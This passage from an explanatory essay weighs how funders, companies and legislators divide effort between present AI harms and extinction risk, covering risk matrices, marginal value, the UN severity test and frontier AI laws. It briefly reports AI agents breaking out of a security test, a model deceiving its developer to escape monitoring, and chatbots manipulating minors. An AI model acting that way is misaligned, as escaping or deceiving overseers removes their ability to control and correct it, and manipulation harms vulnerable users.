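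Participants also preferred the proposal with the highest product to the one that did most for the worst-off group, and to those with the highest sum after a penalty for inequality, so their preference was not just for equality.

The figures for answers given without a chart are less reliable, because many participants seem to have found the numbers confusing. Even when both methods recommended the same proposal, only 42 percent of these answers matched it.

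The experiments give limited support to bargaining. Moore and colleagues asked for the best "compromise", a word that may lead people to look for something every group can accept. The participants were also dividing benefits between groups of people, and it is unfair to give one group $1 while the others get $101. Losing an argument isn't unfair to a moral theory in this way, so the reason for multiplying may not carry over to moral theories, even though the mathematics is the same.

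### Giving each worldview its own budget

Large donors were dividing their money between moral outlooks before philosophers had worked out a theory to justify it. Kaczmarek and colleagues write that philanthropists distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. The best-known version is worldview diversification, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described in 2016 as putting substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. A worldview here combines moral and factual beliefs. For example, someone might believe that future generations matter most and that people today can help them, while someone else might put the health of the world's poorest people first.

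Even a donor with only one moral theory might support several causes, because the first $10 million for a neglected problem often does more good than the tenth. The rest of the case for splitting money between causes depends on how the donor handles moral doubt. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, maximising expected choiceworthiness pushes donors towards longtermism, whereas bargaining between theories would justify something like worldview diversification.

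Coefficient Giving still funds causes that appeal to people with very different worldviews, including AI safety, global health and farm animal welfare. This spending fits worldview diversification, but a donor with a single moral theory might make the same grants if they found good projects in several fields. The grants alone therefore do not show how much credence anyone gives to each worldview.

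Rethink Priorities has built an online moral parliament tool for donors who want to make such judgements explicit. Users decide how many delegates each worldview gets, describe what different projects would achieve, and choose a rule for dividing the budget. They can then change the rule to see how the recommended grants change. If the grants stay much the same, a donor can make them without settling which rule is right. In the funding choice, the grants would change a lot, because Project B's share ranges from nothing to the whole $100 million depending on the rule.

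## Rules for dividing money, research and regulation

Governments, companies and foundations mostly divide their effort by rules simpler than a moral parliament, and each rule contains an assumption about value that its users may not notice.

### The risk matrix

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Staff place each danger in a cell and deal first with those that are both likely and severe. In a matrix for AI, human extinction might go under low likelihood and very high impact. Bias is almost certain, but its total impact is smaller than that of extinction. The environmental effects of data centres are also very likely, and their impact is medium or low compared with that of heavily polluting industries. These placings are rough, and one office might rate the 5 percent risk of extinction in the funding choice as "low" while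 another finds it alarming.

The Institute of Risk Management, a professional body, recommends two principles that suit this approach. Proportionality means that the effort spent on a risk should match its level. Alignment means that managers should look at all their risks together and coordinate their responses. A competent board at a chemical company, for example, would work to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which the company's carbon-heavy business may not survive.

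A risk matrix is a good way to avoid overlooking dangers, but it cannot rank a rare, extreme harm against a frequent, moderate one without a hidden assumption about how much worse the extreme harm is. Suppose an office scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. The last column shows the result if each level of impact counts as ten times as bad as the one below it.

| Harm | Likelihood | Impact | Score with equal steps | Score with tenfold steps |
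|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Bias | 5 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Environmental harm | 4 | 2 | 8 | 40 |

Bias ranks first if the severity scale rises in equal steps, because extinction then counts as only two and a half times as bad. If each step is instead ten times as bad as the last, extinction ranks first by a factor of 200, though the harms are the same. Colouring the cells instead of numbering them doesn't avoid this choice, since someone still has to decide whether "rare but extreme" is red or amber. A matrix can rank two harms without weighing severity against likelihood only when one is at least as likely and at least as bad as the other. Extinction is worse than bias but less likely, so ranking them requires a weight.

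Proportionality has a different problem. In the funding choice, a 5 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 16.4 billion life-years, which is 656,000 times what the 50,000 claimants have lost. If the board divided its $100 million in proportion to the two losses, the claimants would get about $152 between them. Few people who recommend proportionality would accept that split. The rule also ignores how much of each risk money can remove.

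### What the next dollar achieves

Economists call the extra good done by one more unit of spending its marginal value. A board that divides money by marginal value gives each dollar to the project that would do the most good with it, even if another project addresses a larger problem. Polio kills far fewer people than heart disease, but another dollar for polio vaccine might save more lives than another dollar for cardiology.

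Marginal value usually falls as spending rises, because people take the best opportunities first. Suppose the board can fund each project in four equal parts. Project A's staff would start with claimants whose files are easy to find, and Project B's staff would start with the most promising research. These figures are invented, are in life-years, and keep the original totals.

| Spending | Project A | Project B |
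|---|---|---|
| First $25 million | 12,000 | 220,000 |
| Second $25 million | 7,000 | 80,000 |
| Third $25 million | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Fourth $25 million | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 25,000 | 328,000 |

All on Project B: 328,000

$75 million on Project B and $25 million on Project A: 320,000 + 12,000 = 332,000

Even a board that cares only about expected life-years should split the budget, because the last $25 million does more good in Project A. But it should not move a second $25 million to Project A, because that would gain 7,000 life-years and lose 20,000.

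Splitting money isn't always best, since an evaluation laboratory with half the funding it needs may be unable to evaluate anything. Diminishing returns also give a person with $1,000 little reason to split it, because the gift is too small to use up the best opportunities in either field. Moral uncertainty might still be a reason to split it, as it is for donors who practise worldview diversification.

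The value of a grant also depends on what other funders support. Large donors already give far more to AI safety than to work on AI's present effects, so the next dollar for safety may do less than earlier ones did. But the size of a field's budget doesn't show how many good projects still need money. Researchers' time can also have diminishing returns. A tenth audit of one hiring tool will probably teach less than the first audit of a benefits system.

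The rule assumes that the board can estimate what each portion of the money would do and measure all the results in one unit. Someone who thinks the claimants' complaint outweighs any number of tiny risks would reject the table, because it adds the two kinds of life-year together.

### The United Nations test of severity

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, use no common unit of benefit. They expect companies to address all the harm they do to people's rights. A company that cannot address everything at once should begin with the most severe harms, and with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. Severity depends on three things:

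- **Scale:** how grave the harm is.
- **Scope:** how many people it affects.
- **Remediability:** how far anyone can restore the victims to the position they were in before.

An agency that wrongly withheld benefits can repay the money, but it cannot undo the months a family spent without a home. Extinction is as bad as possible on all three counts, since everyone dies and nobody is left to give or receive a remedy. The test counts only people whose rights would be violated, so it reaches this result without estimating how many people might live in the future.

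The test gives likelihood less weight than expected value does. According to a 2012 guide from the UN human rights office, a low probability does not offset high severity. That is sensible advice for a mining company whose dam will probably hold but would drown a village if it failed. But taken to the extreme, it would put extinction first however unlikely, which is close to what troubles people about Pascal's mugging.

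To apply the test, a company first has to identify which harms it might cause or contribute to. A developer of the most powerful models would have to consider extinction, but a firm that sells software for checking benefit claims would not, and its most severe harm might well be wrongful denials. Different companies would therefore work on different problems, which is reasonable because each is responsible for what it does. The test is less useful to the public fund, which caused neither problem.

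### Ranking harms by recorded incidents

Another approach starts with what has already gone wrong. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, rank types of harm using a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Experts had added 816 annotations to it, each recording a kind of harm and the group that suffered it. The method has three steps:

1. Put the groups in order of severity. The example order runs from artists at the bottom, through business, workers and users, to vulnerable groups, government and finally the general public.
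2. For each type of harm, work out what share of the annotations concerns each group.
3. Turn the shares into a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the harm falls mostly on groups near the top of the order.

With nine groups, the score comes to this:

Score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ 9

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73. Financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51.

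This method is attractive because nobody has to decide how many stolen photographs are as bad as one death. But averaging ranks treats every step between neighbouring groups as equal, so it has a hidden weight too. Its "severity" also depends on who suffers rather than how much they suffer, so physical harm would rank last if artists were the only people AI had ever injured or killed.

Vei and colleagues show that small disagreements have little effect on the ranking. It hardly changed when they randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, and political and economic harms stayed on top even after they randomly deleted 80 percent of the annotations. But when people disagree widely about how to order the groups, the score for political and economic harms can range from 0.13 to 0.86.

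Extinction has no score because it has never happened. Annotators could label a harm "potential", but only if it arose from a recorded incident. Collecting more incidents wouldn't solve this. Before *Challenger* exploded, space shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing a crew, so a ranking of past fatal accidents would have had no entry for an explosion at launch. The engineers who warned against the launch relied on what they knew about the seals.

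Incident records help people decide which present harms to tackle first. They can also reveal early signs of something worse, such as when AI agents broke out of a computer security test. Judging the risk of an unprecedented disaster also requires tests of what a system can do and arguments about how it might fail.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Matrices, marginal value and rankings all require people to accept the same scale. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggest cooperating without one through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. People support the same policy for different reasons, without settling whose reasons are right. Stix and Maas recommend this when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example,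 since its supporters disagreed about where rights come from.

Limits on AI that secretly steers what people see and believe could win support in this way. One legislator might vote for them because companies exploit their users today, and another because a future government could use the same tools to make its values permanent. Stix and Maas see similar opportunities for agreement on rules for military AI, action against disinformation, and standards for publishing research that criminals could misuse. They also list research that both camps need, such as whether publicly naming companies with biased or unsafe products gets them to fix those products, and whether codes of ethics change what programmers do.

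The historical evidence that unity gives scientists more influence is suggestive but thin. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost influence as a result. Two or three selected cases cannot show that unity determined the outcomes, especially since the American and Soviet governments had other reasons to sign a treaty.

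Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has settled how far it extends. They also warn that it may end a debate that would have led to a better policy, or become a mere slogan. Everyone can promise "responsible AI" without doing anything differently, whereas a certification scheme with named tests obliges companies to act.

The approach also needs a policy that both sides want. Independent audits for both bias and dangerous capabilities would qualify. Projects A and B would not, so the board could reach this kind of agreement only if someone designed a third project.

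### What lawmakers have done

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both kinds of harm. The European Commission's list of banned practices includes social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the use of biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics. The Act classes other uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants and deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits.

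Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks to public health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents.

These parts do not all apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first bans took effect in February 2025, and a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes followed on 2 December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk uses. National Law Review reports that the rules for employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure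 were delayed from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will not apply until August 2028.

As a result, in late 2026 the EU can enforce its rules on the most powerful models but not most of its rules on hiring software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The same amendment added the ban on sexual deepfakes and allowed more organisations to use sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. The official reasons may be incomplete, but a wish to reduce the burden on business explains the delay better than fear of extinction does, so the delay is weak evidence for the distraction claim.

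The American state laws are much narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped human control.

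The law's threshold of fifty deaths is far below the million that usually mark a catastrophic risk, so it covers terrible accidents that come nowhere near threatening humanity. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

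New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) uses the same definition of catastrophic risk but allows only 72 hours for most incident reports. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

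The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is less than 0.6 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the heaviest duties. A rule in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) could matter more than the fines. It generally bars large developers from building, releasing or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

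Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely modelled on the other two. The main difference, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is that large developers must pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 2028 as the start of that duty. Such an audit can show that a company followed the rules and its own plan, but the plan itself may be weak.

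OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their support counts against the idea that AI companies want only to regulate themselves, but the bill lets each developer write its own safety plan, which makes it fairly easy for developers to support.

| Law | Discriminatory uses | Severe risks from the most powerful models | Position in early December 2026 |
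|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some banned, others high-risk | Covered | Bans and model rules apply; high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Covered; most incidents reported within 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Not covered | Covered; most incidents reported within 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not covered | Covered; yearly outside audits from 2028 | Starts 1 January 2027 |

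The state laws require large developers to assess dangerous capabilities before anything has gone wrong, which avoids the main weakness of incident records. Incident reports will also build up a record, but the public will see only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

None of the three state laws would have helped the families whom the Dutch tax authority falsely accused of fraud. The authority's risk profiles needed far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and the families lost money and security through many separate decisions. The single-incident requirement also excludes accumulative risk, since the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario build up over years.

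A legislature that passes a narrow law on frontier models can address other AI harms in separate laws. The Paypers notes that New York already requires AI companions to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to try to detect suicidal thoughts. In October 2026 the governor signed another law that, from June 2027, restricts manipulative chatbot behaviour towards minors.

In Illinois, however, a law meant to prevent AI catastrophes may limit action on present harms. The law, SB 315, also stops local governments from regulating AI, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. If that clause covers more than frontier models, Chicago could not pass its own rules on biased hiring software.
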